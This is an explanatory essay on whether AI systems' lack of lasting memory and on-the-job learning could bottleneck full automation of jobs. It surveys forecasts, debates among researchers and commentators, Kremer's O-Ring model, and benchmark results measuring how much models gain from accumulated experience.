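# Memory and algorithmic innovation as possible bottlenecks to full automation by AI

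## What full automation means and how language models remember

Language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do many of the individual tasks that make up an office job. Whether they can take over the whole job may depend on whether they get better by doing it. Suppose an AI system replaces an accountant at a mid-sized company. On its first day it records invoices, reconciles bank statements and drafts the tax return, each about as well as a competent person would. On its hundredth day it does these tasks no better. It still books one supplier's deposits as expenses, although the finance director has corrected it most weeks since the first. By then, a human accountant would know how to book that supplier's deposits, know which managers send their receipts late, and have found a quicker way to close the month.

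Someone could write the correction down and give it to the system every morning. Much of the dispute is about how far that would help. The underlying question is whether full automation requires something that scaling (bigger models, more data, more computing power) will not supply and, if so, how much that will delay it. People who argue about this often have different end points in mind and don't always mean the same thing by "memory", so the terms need careful definition.

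### Which end point

Full automation means that AI does every task in a job or sector, with no human filling gaps. Anything less is partial automation, which can still be very large. For example, if AI does 95 per cent of an accountant's work and a person spends an afternoon each week on the rest, the job is only partially automated.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in October 2023 using a stricter version. They defined an occupation as fully automatable once unaided machines can do it "better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so an occupation can meet the definition even if every firm still employs people to do it. "Full automation of labor" is the point at which all occupations are fully automatable.

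The same survey asked a separate group of respondents when machines would outdo people at every *task*. Since jobs consist of tasks, the two forecasts should be nearly the same. Yet the combined forecasts gave an even chance of machines outdoing people at every task by 2047, and of every occupation becoming automatable only by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know what accounts for the gap and think it may be an effect of framing. Nobody asked the respondents how long machines would take to go from doing an accountant's tasks to doing the accountant's job, so the 69-year gap is not a reliable estimate of that. Forecast dates like these are hard to interpret without knowing which question the respondents were answering.

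People most often confuse the automation of coding, of AI research and of the whole economy. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast of AI progress, has separate milestones for them, with fairly exact tests:

- An **Automated Coder** could replace all the human programmers at a leading AI developer. Take the programmers away, give the AI 5 per cent of the developer's computing power, and the work goes as fast as it would with the programmers and no AI.
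- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** passes that test and also has the research taste of the developer's best human researcher. Research taste here covers choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.
- A **Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI** could fully automate 95 per cent of the remote-work jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare.

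Only the last of these applies to the accountant. It still leaves out jobs that require physical presence, such as surgery and lorry driving, which the survey's "full automation of labor" includes.

During the three months of preparation, a developer could train a model on the records of each job, so a system might pass the test without learning anything after it starts work. The test doesn't measure whether the system would still do the job well a year later, with new clients and new tax rules.

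The targets need separating because a lack of lasting memory may affect them very differently. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, names learning on the job as one of two limits of present AI that seem especially plausible to him (the other is how much data the systems need). But he is unsure that AI research needs this ability to speed up dramatically through automation, and he expects new methods for learning on the job to start arriving soon after research does speed up. If he is right, AI research could be automated before AI can learn on the job, and could then produce that ability. The accountant's job would then be automated sooner than one would expect from looking at that job alone.

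Transformative AI is a looser end point because it is defined by its effects. It is AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution. This use of the term goes back to *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It also gives a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in several ways. AI could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs worldwide or over half of all wages. Or it could do everything human scientists do in developing some technology that then drives a transition as large as the industrial revolution. AI-centred surveillance or weapons could also count, if their effects were large enough. Karnofsky says explicitly that such systems might lack many human abilities.

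So AI could be transformative while the accountant still has her job. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in the news outlet Transformer's article *Teaching AI to learn*, holds something like this view. He thinks language models would still have a transformational impact if they stayed at about their current level and had no way to learn on the job. One can agree with him and also believe that full automation is impossible until that changes.

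### Where a language model holds information

"Memory" in this dispute means what a model retains and can use later. Memory chips matter here only because they limit how much context a model can hold.

Most of what a language model can do is stored in its *weights*, billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little until the model's output is useful. They encode the rules of double-entry bookkeeping, English grammar and a good deal of tax law. After the developer releases the model, the weights normally stay fixed. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change them, as Transformer points out. Developers update the weights by training and releasing a new version, so a model's abilities change in steps, on the developer's schedule. Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik criticise this in a March 2026 paper. As The Indian Express summarises the paper in *Why AI systems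 don't learn on their own*, all the learning takes place before deployment, and human engineers run all of it.

The *context window* is the text that a model can take into account at one time, such as its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents it has opened. Its length is measured in tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes. A token is about three quarters of an English word. A window of 128,000 tokens holds roughly a 300-page book, according to the essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, and Transformer reports that several models now accept one or two million tokens. The model stores some intermediate results for every token in the window. These results are called the KV cache, and they take up space on the chips.

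In *in-context learning*, a language model adapts to examples or instructions in its window without any change to its weights. For example, if the window contains three invoices with the right account codes, the model will often code a fourth correctly. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) calls in-context learning the only adaptable component of a language model. It is quick and needs few examples, but it lasts only as long as the relevant text stays in the window.

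Long jobs overflow the context window. The usual remedy is *compaction*, which replaces a long context with a summary so that work can continue. It can reduce hours of work to a few thousand tokens. The model can no longer use anything the summary leaves out, unless a copy exists somewhere else.

That somewhere else is *external memory*, meaning notes, files, databases and saved skills that are kept outside the model and brought into its context when needed. When a chatbot seems to recall a remark from last month, it is normally using external memory. Transformer describes the chat memory of Claude, Anthropic's model, as a separate database that the model can consult much as it would a web link or an attached file. Such a store can grow far larger than any context window, but the model can use only what is brought back into the window, so a person or program has to find the relevant part.

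When the accountant's session ends at six in the evening, the context window empties and no longer holds the finance director's remark about the deposits. The weights are the same as they were on the day of release. The system or a colleague may have saved the remark to a file, which doesn't change the weights either. In that case, the model will handle the deposits correctly the next day, provided that the software loads the file and the model applies it. If nobody saved the remark, the model starts the next morning without it, as it did the first.

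*The AI Hippocampus*, a survey by Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), classifies memory differently. It calls the knowledge in the weights "implicit" memory and external stores "explicit" memory. It adds "agentic" memory for the persistent record that an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) keeps and manages across interactions. In the terms used above, agentic memory is mostly external memory plus some skill at using it.

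The term *continual learning* causes more confusion. In the broad sense, it means improving from a stream of experience while keeping earlier abilities, whether the change is in the weights or in stored notes. Many researchers use it only for changes to the weights, and Transformer even defines learning itself that way. Under the narrow definition, a system that uses its notes to make fewer mistakes every month has learned nothing. The broad sense is better for a forecast, because a company that wants its books done doesn't care whether the improvement is in the weights or in the notes. Continual learning that changes the model's weights after deployment can be called *weight-based learning*.

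Changing the weights risks *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model learns new tasks at the expense of its proficiency on old ones (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025, *Introducing Nested Learning*). An AI accountant that trained every night on one client's books might handle that client very well but get worse at tax returns.

### The comparison with amnesia

Writers on this subject often compare language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who can no longer form new long-term memories. Behrouz and colleagues liken a patient's memories from before the injury to what training put into the model's weights, and the patient's short stretch of the present to the text in the model's context window. New information in the window never reaches the parts of the network that store long-term knowledge, so the model starts each session in the same state. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*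 extends the comparison to external memory. Patients use diaries, whiteboards and notebooks to reconstruct their situation without remembering it, and an AI system can use files in the same way.

The comparison with amnesia describes the mechanism well, but it is a less reliable guide to what the system can do at work. Allen (2018), in *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia*, reviews patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure central to forming new memories. Many of them retain very little after about half a minute of distraction, whereas a model's context window holds a book or more and distraction does not empty it. Patients also typically lose some memories from before the injury, while a session removes nothing from a model's weights.

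A language model benefits less from practice than a person with this kind of amnesia. Such patients, Allen reports, can still acquire skills. The best-known case is H.M., who lost the ability to form new memories of events after brain surgery for epilepsy. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of having done the task before. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, a paper on what such cases establish, adds that H.M. was given spoken instructions again each time and used them, a detail that popular accounts tend to omit. He therefore had both the instructions and the skill he had gained from practice. A language model with a good file of notes also gets the instructions again each time, but practice doesn't change its weights.

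The brain comparisons in this literature conflict. Behrouz and colleagues liken the language model to a patient whose hippocampus no longer works, while Jia and colleagues liken external stores, with software that searches them, to a hippocampus. Both comparisons are reasonable, but choosing between them nearly decides whether memory is a bottleneck. If searchable files can function as a hippocampus, today's systems already have one, though perhaps a poor one, and better files may be enough.

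### Bottleneck or drag

If present systems lack something, that could hold back full automation in two ways. A *bottleneck* would prevent full automation until the missing piece was supplied, regardless of any further scaling or engineering. A *drag* would let progress continue but make it slower or more expensive.

For the accountant, lasting memory is a bottleneck if the finance director must keep correcting the system no matter how large the model or how long its context window. It is a drag if a large enough file of notes solves the problem but the company has to pay for the model to reread the whole file every morning. If a person has to keep the file in order, the automation is still partial.

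The line between a drag and a bottleneck depends on price. Grace and colleagues require machines to do the job more cheaply than people, so a drag that costs more than the accountant's salary blocks full automation just as a bottleneck would. Cheaper computing can remove a drag, but removing a bottleneck requires finding the missing method, and it is much harder to predict when research will do that. The same limitation can also be a drag on AI research and a bottleneck for accountancy.

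Some researchers expect that memory won't be a bottleneck for long. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom Transformer also quotes, thinks that continued scaling will produce learning indistinguishable from that of humans, with no special effort.

Even a real bottleneck does not necessarily delay full automation, which also requires other things, such as reliability and, for much of the economy, capable robots. If those arrive in 2040 and the missing memory method arrives in 2032, the lack of the method causes no delay. If they are ready in 2030 instead, waiting for the method delays full automation by two years.

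## Which work needs memory that lasts

The finance director's correction about the supplier's deposits fits in one sentence, so a note could permanently fix that error. An accountant also learns things in her first year that are harder to write down, such as which managers' explanations for a missing receipt she should check. Whether a lack of lasting memory prevents the full automation of a job depends on how much of the job requires this second kind of knowledge.

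### Where the knowledge for a task comes from

Some tasks rely on knowledge that is much the same across workplaces, such as tax law, and a developer can train a model on it before release. Other knowledge exists only inside one workplace but is available on the first day, like a list of account codes, so the employer can put it in a briefing. Some local knowledge builds up over months of work, but people can record it in a file of notes as they go. The difficult tasks depend on local knowledge that builds up slowly and can't be fully recorded in a file.

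A file can hold examples as well as rules. A translator may be unable to explain what a client likes, but an AI given fifty of her drafts with the client's corrections would learn much of it in context. A task is difficult in this sense only if rules and saved examples leave out something that matters.

The table applies this to a translator, a software maintainer (someone who keeps an existing program working) and a campaign manager, whose position is close to a company founder's.

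| Job | Task | Knowledge it needs | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | Translate a standard sales contract | Two languages and some law | Training before release |
| Translator | Use the client's approved terms | A glossary | A briefing on the first day |
| Translator | Match the tone the client likes | Months of corrections | Mostly saved drafts and corrections |
| Translator | Notice that the original is wrong and ask the right engineer | The client's products and people | Notes in part, experience for the rest |
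| Software maintainer | Fix a bug that a test reproduces | Programming, and the code itself | Training, plus reading the code |
| Software maintainer | Know which parts of the program depend on each other | A map of the code | Rereading the code, or notes |
| Software maintainer | Know why an odd-looking line is there | The program's history | Comments, if someone wrote them |
| Software maintainer | Judge which change will cause trouble in a year | How earlier changes turned out | Largely experience |
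| Campaign manager | Draft a speech | Writing and general politics | Training before release |
| Campaign manager | Follow the rules on donations | Election law and the campaign's accounts | Training and a briefing |
| Campaign manager | Keep allies together | Months of dealings with particular people | Largely experience |
| Campaign manager | Decide when to change the message | Reactions that come late and only once | Largely experience |

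The last column is a matter of judgement, and people who do these jobs might change some entries. Still, the jobs differ considerably in how much they need lasting memory. Most of the translator's tasks need only training, a briefing or saved examples. An agency could automate nearly all of them and keep one person to handle queries about unclear source texts.

The maintainer's job is more mixed. Coding agents, AI systems that write and change software by themselves, explore a program's code in one session and then explore it again in the next, according to Snorkel AI. After a task or two, a human has a rough mental model of the code and stops exploring. But the agent can reread the code, so the repetition is a drag that takes time and money without preventing the work. Rereading helps less with judging which change will cause trouble in a year, since much of the evidence was never in the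 code.

A campaign manager relies most on things nobody could have told her in advance. She knows in October which allies will hold firm because she has dealt with them all summer. A good diary would help her successor, but few candidates would accept it as a replacement for her.

### Getting better at one workplace

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks that much office work depends on experience of this sort. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, describes spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips to publicise and help write essays. These are short tasks with text as both input and output, which ought to suit the models, but he rated their work five out of ten. He was more bothered that they didn't improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking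 about what the audience liked, but with a model he could only rewrite the instructions. He concluded that people are useful at work more because they build up context, examine their own failures and find small improvements as they practise than because of their raw intelligence.

Patel illustrates this with a saxophone lesson. A student makes one attempt to play, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practiced. Patel argues that no student would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became. He therefore estimated that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had argued on the podcast that even if progress stalled, AI would automate white-collar tasks within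 five years, because data on them is easy enough to collect.

The students in this story have never held a saxophone, whereas a language model that takes over an office job has already read more about the work than any new employee. A closer comparison might be a professional saxophonist who joins a band and gets notes on how it plays, which would help her a great deal. Patel used the story again in August 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, to argue that AI cannot do whole jobs as well as people if it can carry only text files from one session to the next. That follows only if much of what a workplace teaches is like learning to play the instrument rather than learning the band's set list.

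Patel gives a better example in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, from a conversation at a dinner. A biologist said that her recent work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was textbook image classification and that a model could easily be trained to do it. Patel answers that it isn't worth building a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the laboratory's next small task. He says human workers are valuable because they don't need a custom training process for each task. He adds that even one person's tasks differ from day to day, so no fixed set of skills could automate a single job.

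Patel's case depends on these premises:

- People become valuable at work mainly through practice there. This is an empirical claim about jobs, and one could test it by measuring how output rises with length of service. Patel's evidence is his own editors.
- Instructions and saved text can't carry most of what practice teaches. This is empirical too, and the answer probably varies by job. Patel himself makes a partial exception for software engineering because so much of it is text.
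- Training a model separately for each small local skill will remain too expensive or too difficult. This is a forecast about engineering and prices, and it could become false without any new kind of memory.

Zvi Mowshowitz's reply, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, mostly disputes the premise about instructions and saved text. When Patel wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs and became good once he had shown it his own versions, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. Mowshowitz suggests saving a set of such exercises and loading them at the start of every session. Patel also complains that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undoes an optimisation they had worked out together, because compaction dropped the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggests writing the reason into the code as a comment, where the agent will see it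 before changing anything, though he admits he doesn't know whether this works yet.

He also thinks people underrate how much employers invest in training humans. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and a residency that loses money. Hardly anyone has put comparable effort into training one AI "employee". But much of a doctor's training supplies general knowledge that a model already has, so the fair comparison is with what an employer spends teaching its own ways of working. That sum is smaller, and a firm would have to spend it on the AI system again whenever those ways changed.

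Mowshowitz also objects that Patel's work is unusual. He suggests that most hours of white-collar work are not bespoke and do not change the worker in subtle ways. Neither he nor Patel, who takes the opposite view, offers data. Someone forecasting full automation of one occupation would do better to list its tasks, as in the table above, than to rely on either man's impression of office work in general.

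The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, disputes the premise about training. He thinks simple fine-tuning (a short round of further training) with a little reinforcement learning would handle Patel's podcast tasks, but nobody has yet made this an easy feature to use. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Greenblatt says people may learn at work in a similar way, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Present models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he considers both to be differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He thinks the main limit on most useful tasks is something other than learning on the job, since models are still clumsy or confused in ways that have nothing to do with memory. If so, solving memory would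 not yet fully automate jobs.

Nathan Lambert rejects the comparison with employees altogether. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he likens AI developers to engineers who are turning the Wright brothers' aeroplane into a 737 and are no longer trying to build a bird. He expects language-model systems to learn continually, though not as humans do, and cites the improvement in ChatGPT's memory feature as an early sign. He thinks a system that picks up context fast enough will appear to learn.

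Lambert also writes that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the range of human abilities) does not require replacing humans one for one, and that augmenting human labour may be better than recreating it. That is a reasonable view of where AI progress should go, but it leaves open whether full automation needs better memory.

### Work that nobody can replay

In June 2026 Patel made a different argument about training in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He says the leading developers are betting that reinforcement learning on millions of tasks with checkable answers will produce general problem-solving ability. He thinks the tasks must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that resets exactly.

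Coding fits this description very well. A developer can take a program with a missing feature, make a thousand identical copies and set an agent to work on each. Office tasks on a computer are nearly as easy to check, since an order either arrived or it didn't. But a thousand agents can't practise on the same Amazon checkout page, because Amazon will detect and block them. Developers have to build imitation websites instead, which takes a lot of labour. Patel thinks this partly explains why computer use has improved more slowly than coding. He expects the problem to ease once AI can build accurate copies itself.

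No one can make such a copy of an election, a lawsuit or a new company. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun an election campaign a thousand times with one decision changed to find out which one won it. Patel concludes that a system must learn a lot from a small amount of messy experience to become good at such work.

It is hard to dispute that elections can't be replayed, or that present models need vastly more practice than people (Patel says they are a millionth as sample-efficient in training, which is best read as a rough order of magnitude). But the argument also depends on the premise that skill gained in replayable domains won't transfer well enough to the others, which Patel calls an open empirical question. His evidence is a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when it has to work with long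 ones. Patel asks why skill should carry over from office exercises to building a company if it doesn't carry over from short tasks to long ones. He concedes that he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, since Amodei was explaining a problem with the length of the text, not with unfamiliar kinds of work.

The argument is also partly about sample efficiency, meaning how much experience a system needs in order to learn. A system that remembered every campaign perfectly but needed ten thousand of them to learn anything useful would be a poor campaign manager. If another system learned quickly from one campaign but forgot it afterwards, it could still manage that campaign well, provided that the record of it fitted in the context window. Founders and campaign managers need both sample efficiency and lasting memory, and a method that supplies one may not supply the other.

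Deploying many copies might make up for slow learning. A commenter on Patel's December 2025 essay imagines an AI organisation with tens of thousands of copies that decides what data to collect and which practice environments to build. It might need a thousand times as much experience as a person and still learn a new job sooner. The commenter makes an exception for winning a war, because no one can send a thousand copies into a thousand wars. Patel's examples fall at different points between these extremes. Courts hear many similar small claims every year, and shops open every week, so copies could pool a lot of experience of both. They would have much less experience of US presidential elections, which happen once every four years.

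Patel also sets out another answer from optimists, that a long context window could give a model the experience a worker gains on the job. Managers often say that a new employee is not a net gain for at least six months. If those six months could fit into a context window, the model would have the same experience to draw on without any change to its weights. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a worker who reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks at talking speed for six hours gets through roughly 100,000 tokens a day. That is about 35 million a year, so six months would need around 18 million, or nine times a window of two million. Screen recordings take far more tokens. At two images a second, a million tokens cover about half an hour, and 10 billion cover eight months.

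Epoch AI accepts that a text record misses much of how people work, and that companies would have to digitise more of what happens in them before a model could read it. The campaign manager's most useful conversations, for example, may take place in a car. Patel objects that the stored record can't keep growing with every day and every user. People compress what they learn, and he believes this helps them apply it to new cases. A longer context window would not settle whether learning works this way.

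### Other reasons to expect a gap

Some researchers think AI models lack something other than memory. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about continual learning on the podcast in November 2025. But he put more weight on generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations, and he thinks models are much worse at it than people. He compared them to a student who wins programming contests after ten thousand hours of practice, but who might be a worse hire than someone who did nearly as well after a hundred. He also expected a new "age of research" to begin in 2026, after five years in which scaling had driven progress, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

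Poor generalisation would limit what any form of memory can do. Suppose the AI accountant has a note that one supplier's deposits are not expenses. A person would apply that note to other suppliers with the same terms, but a system that generalises badly might need a separate note for each.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that current agents lack continual learning, intelligence, computer use, and the ability to handle images and other media. If he is right, fixing memory would remove only one of several obstacles. Karpathy also doesn't think AI has to copy the way animals learn. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Mowshowitz reports Karpathy's view that the aim is to build useful things, and that what developers know how to build is more like ghosts than animals.

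In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, set out the "big world" hypothesis that in many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent acting in it. However large the agent is, it can't store the right action for every situation, so it does better to keep learning about the part of the world it is in. This is a reason to expect that no amount of training before release will be enough. A model trained on every published account of campaigning, for example, would still have no information about the allies of the candidate it was helping.

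The hypothesis is plausible for politics but much less so for coding invoices, where a few situations recur. It also leaves open where the new learning has to be stored. For example, notes updated daily might be enough to keep track of the candidate's allies.

Sutton and David Silver develop a related idea in *The Era of Experience*. They expect future agents to learn from long streams of experience instead of short exchanges. Mowshowitz points out that their leading existing example is AlphaProof, which learned by interacting with a formal proof system. Anyone can rerun a proof checker as often as they like, so AlphaProof's success is not evidence against Patel's claim about domains that nobody can replay.

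In their March 2026 paper, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik propose an architecture that combines learning by watching with learning by acting and switches between them on its own. *Ingest*, a set of published notes on the paper, objects that they consider only the weights, when the whole system can already learn after deployment as people revise its prompts, tools and tests, even though the model stays the same. The objection is fair, but if a person has to make those revisions, the automation is still partial.

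Anthropic's researchers have been the most confident that the gap will close soon. Transformer reports that Amodei said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Both said continual learning is within reach, which is compatible with Patel's view that AI needs it.

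By early October 2026, Douglas's prediction had less than three months left. In August, Patel still described continual learning as something yet to arrive. If "satisfying" means that a deployed system gets better at a job the way a person does, the public evidence is against the prediction so far, although an unreleased system could change that. The prediction looks better on a looser reading, since *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that newer models use their notes more successfully than earlier ones, which tended to bring up notes where they didn't belong.

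*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult's range and level of mental abilities. It splits those abilities into ten areas, following a long-established theory of human intelligence, and gives each area 10 per cent of the total. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57, but both scored zero for storing long-term memories, and that zero is the most quoted number in this dispute. One ability in this area is linking a correction to the setting in which someone gave it and applying it consistently afterwards without a reminder, which is close to the accountant's problem. The project's website still gave the same two totals in August 2026, by which time both models were out of date.

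Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score is not a direct predictor of automation. The score of zero is evidence that the models had no lasting memory of their own. Reynolds (2025) writes in *From Checklists to Clusters* that long contexts and external retrieval only imitate lasting memory. An employer would need to know whether the imitation is good enough for the work, which a score for the model alone does not measure.

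Reynolds also objects to the equal weights, under which a system that can't retain anything could in principle still score 90 out of 100. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores so that a strong area can't make up for a weak one. For retrieving long-term memories, for example, GPT-5 got 67 out of 100 for fluency and 0 for avoiding made-up answers. The ordinary average is 33.5, while the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root, is 0.1. Someone forecasting automation similarly has to decide whether a system's strength at some tasks in a job can make up for its weakness at others.

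### Nineteen tasks out of twenty

If a job has twenty necessary tasks and AI can do nineteen of them, a person still has to do the last one. Full automation is therefore a much stricter test than a high average score, and a single task that needs lasting memory can prevent it.

The economist Michael Kremer gave this idea a mathematical form in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). He named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model a product requires *n* tasks, and the quality of each is a number *q* between 0 and 1, the share of the product's full value that survives that task on average. Leaving out capital, output is

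*Y* = *n* × *B* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ,

where *B* is output per task when every task goes perfectly. Because the qualities multiply, doing more of one task can't make up for doing another badly.

If a product depends on twenty tasks, each done with a quality of 0.99, it keeps 82 per cent of its full value. If the quality of one task falls to 0.5, the product keeps only 41 per cent, although the average quality is still about 0.97. If it falls to zero, the product has no value.

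The formula also implies that a person who does the last task well becomes more valuable as AI improves at the others, so the company has a stronger reason to keep her for that task. Raising the last task from 0.5 to 1 adds less than one per cent of the full value when the other nineteen are at 0.8, but 41 per cent when they are at 0.99.

Kremer's multiplication fits tasks where one failure spoils the rest, but not every job is like that. A campaign can survive a dull press release, for example. A forecaster has to check which tasks it fits and pay particular attention to rare cases. A reader pointed out in a comment on Dwarkesh Podcast that many jobs have a long tail of unusual situations, and that replacing a person completely is very different from complementing one. Saved examples are also scarcest for the unusual situations.

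If twenty accountants each spend 5 per cent of their time on the one task that AI can't do, a single accountant could do it for all of them, and the other nineteen jobs would go. This partial automation would have most of the economic effect of full automation. But it works only if the company can separate the task from the rest of the work. That is often hard when the task depends on long experience, because people gain the experience by doing the other work. An accountant who no longer sees ordinary receipts, for example, will soon have little idea whose explanations to doubt.

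A company can sometimes change the job so that the difficult task disappears. It could require the supplier to mark deposits on a machine-readable invoice, so nobody would need to remember how that supplier bills. It could give the managers company cards that match each payment to a record, which would prevent most of the missing receipts. Mowshowitz expects that, over time, people will often build around what models can do instead of giving up when a model doesn't fit a job designed for a human. Redesign works best where the company controls the process and the local knowledge exists only because the process is untidy.

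Simplifying the work helps far less when the knowledge is about people the organization doesn't control. A campaign, for example, can't make its allies report their loyalties on a standard form. Campaigns, lawsuits and start-ups also have opponents, so a team using simplified methods that are good enough for bookkeeping may lose to a rival whose manager remembers what happened months earlier.

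## Testing whether a system improves with experience

A company that uses an AI system in its accounts department would want to know how much better the system will be on its hundredth day than on its first, but most published scores don't measure this. A benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems) usually tests a model on one task at a time and clears the context window between tasks, so the model can't use what it worked out earlier. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) compares this to restarting your life from scratch every time you do something. Time horizons also come from tests of this kind.

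A high score on such a benchmark shows what a system can do when it is first deployed, so a system that improves every week could get the same score as one that never improves.

Running the same tasks in a row without clearing the memory isn't enough if earlier tasks don't help with later ones. Asawa's example is a series of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, where solving one problem gives little help with the next. Tests of recall are also insufficient, because they check whether a system can find a fact from a long conversation but not whether it acts on that fact. The AI accountant might quote the finance director's correction word for word and still book the deposits as expenses.

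According to Asawa, a sequence of tasks tests learning only if the tasks share something that the system couldn't have known in advance. The system also needs room to improve and feedback, such as an error message or a score.

### Learning gain

Learning gain is a system's score with its earlier experience minus its score without it. To measure it, testers run the same system twice on the same sequence of tasks. In one run the system keeps whatever it has picked up, and in the other they wipe its memory before every task. For task *t*, the gain is

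*g*ₜ = *r*ₜ (with memory) − *r*ₜ (without memory),

where *r* is the score. Anything that makes a task easy or hard for that system affects both scores, so the difference should show only what the experience was worth.

Suppose two systems each code 100 invoices for the same company. System A gets 90 right with its memory wiped and 92 with its memory intact. System B gets 60 right without memory and 80 with it. A is more accurate in both runs, but memory adds only 2 correct invoices for A, compared with 20 for B.

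That comparison is a little unfair to A, which had only ten invoices left to improve on. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (average with memory − average without memory) ÷ (maximum − average without memory).

A's normalised gain is 2 ÷ 10, or 20 per cent, and B's is 20 ÷ 40, or 50 per cent, so B is still the better learner.

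The company should still choose A, which makes 8 mistakes where B makes 20. Full automation depends on how well a system performs with its memory intact, and a system that was good enough from the start would not need to learn. The gain helps with forecasting because it shows how much of the score came from experience. It doesn't show that B will overtake A, since B may already have learned all it will.

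Gain can also be negative. A system that writes down a wrong rule and keeps following it does worse than one that forgets everything.

### Six domains, with and without memory

Asawa and colleagues applied this measure to 301 problems, arranged in one sequence for each of six domains:

- **Databases:** 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores more for using fewer.
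- **Software:** 19 bugs in two open-source programs. The system scores more for fixing each in fewer steps.
- **Radio:** 90 scans of a band of frequencies. The system must map all the transmitters, including those that have gone quiet.
- **Disease:** 20 sets of patient data from five studies of an invented illness, each with its own biases and its own names for things. The system estimates survival for 36 groups of people.
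- **Poker:** 120 hands against opponents whose fixed habits a player can discover and exploit.
- **Sales:** 12 yearly forecasts for a furniture retailer with three shops. The system sees only one shop's figures at a time.

Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience ought to help with it.

The database sequence is the closest to office work. The column names are obscured, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. Once a system has learned this, it doesn't need to check again. After question 20, the database changes. For example, a new price column appears beside the old one, and the old prices should no longer be used. The system then has to notice which of the things it learned are no longer correct.

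This sequence also includes a real case in which the model with the higher score gained less from experience. Both Claude Opus 4.7, from Anthropic, and Gemini 3 Flash, a much cheaper model from Google, kept their whole history in the context window. Opus scored 15.7 out of 40 with a gain of 9.6, while Gemini started lower and scored 15.0 with a gain of 11.5.

Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and memory method. The best was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context, which achieved 25.4 per cent of the gain available to it. The table shows the models tested with more than one method. Rewards are scaled so that 0 is the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with no memory and 100 is the maximum. Snorkel AI, which helped to build the benchmark, publishes a leaderboard called *Continual Learning Bench* with slightly different figures for the same systems, so the table gives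 both versions of the gain.

| Model | How it kept its experience | Reward (%) | Gain (%), Asawa and colleagues | Gain (%), Snorkel AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole history in context | 22.3 | 25.4 | 24.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, with compaction | 19.0 | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 3.5 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Whole history in context | 20.1 | 20.1 | 18.9 |
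| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which saves and retrieves facts | 15.1 | 20.2 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex, with compaction | 6.6 | 14.6 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which maintains a playbook | 4.6 | 8.6 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 8.0 | 7.8 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | −0.2 | 9.4 | 8.1 |
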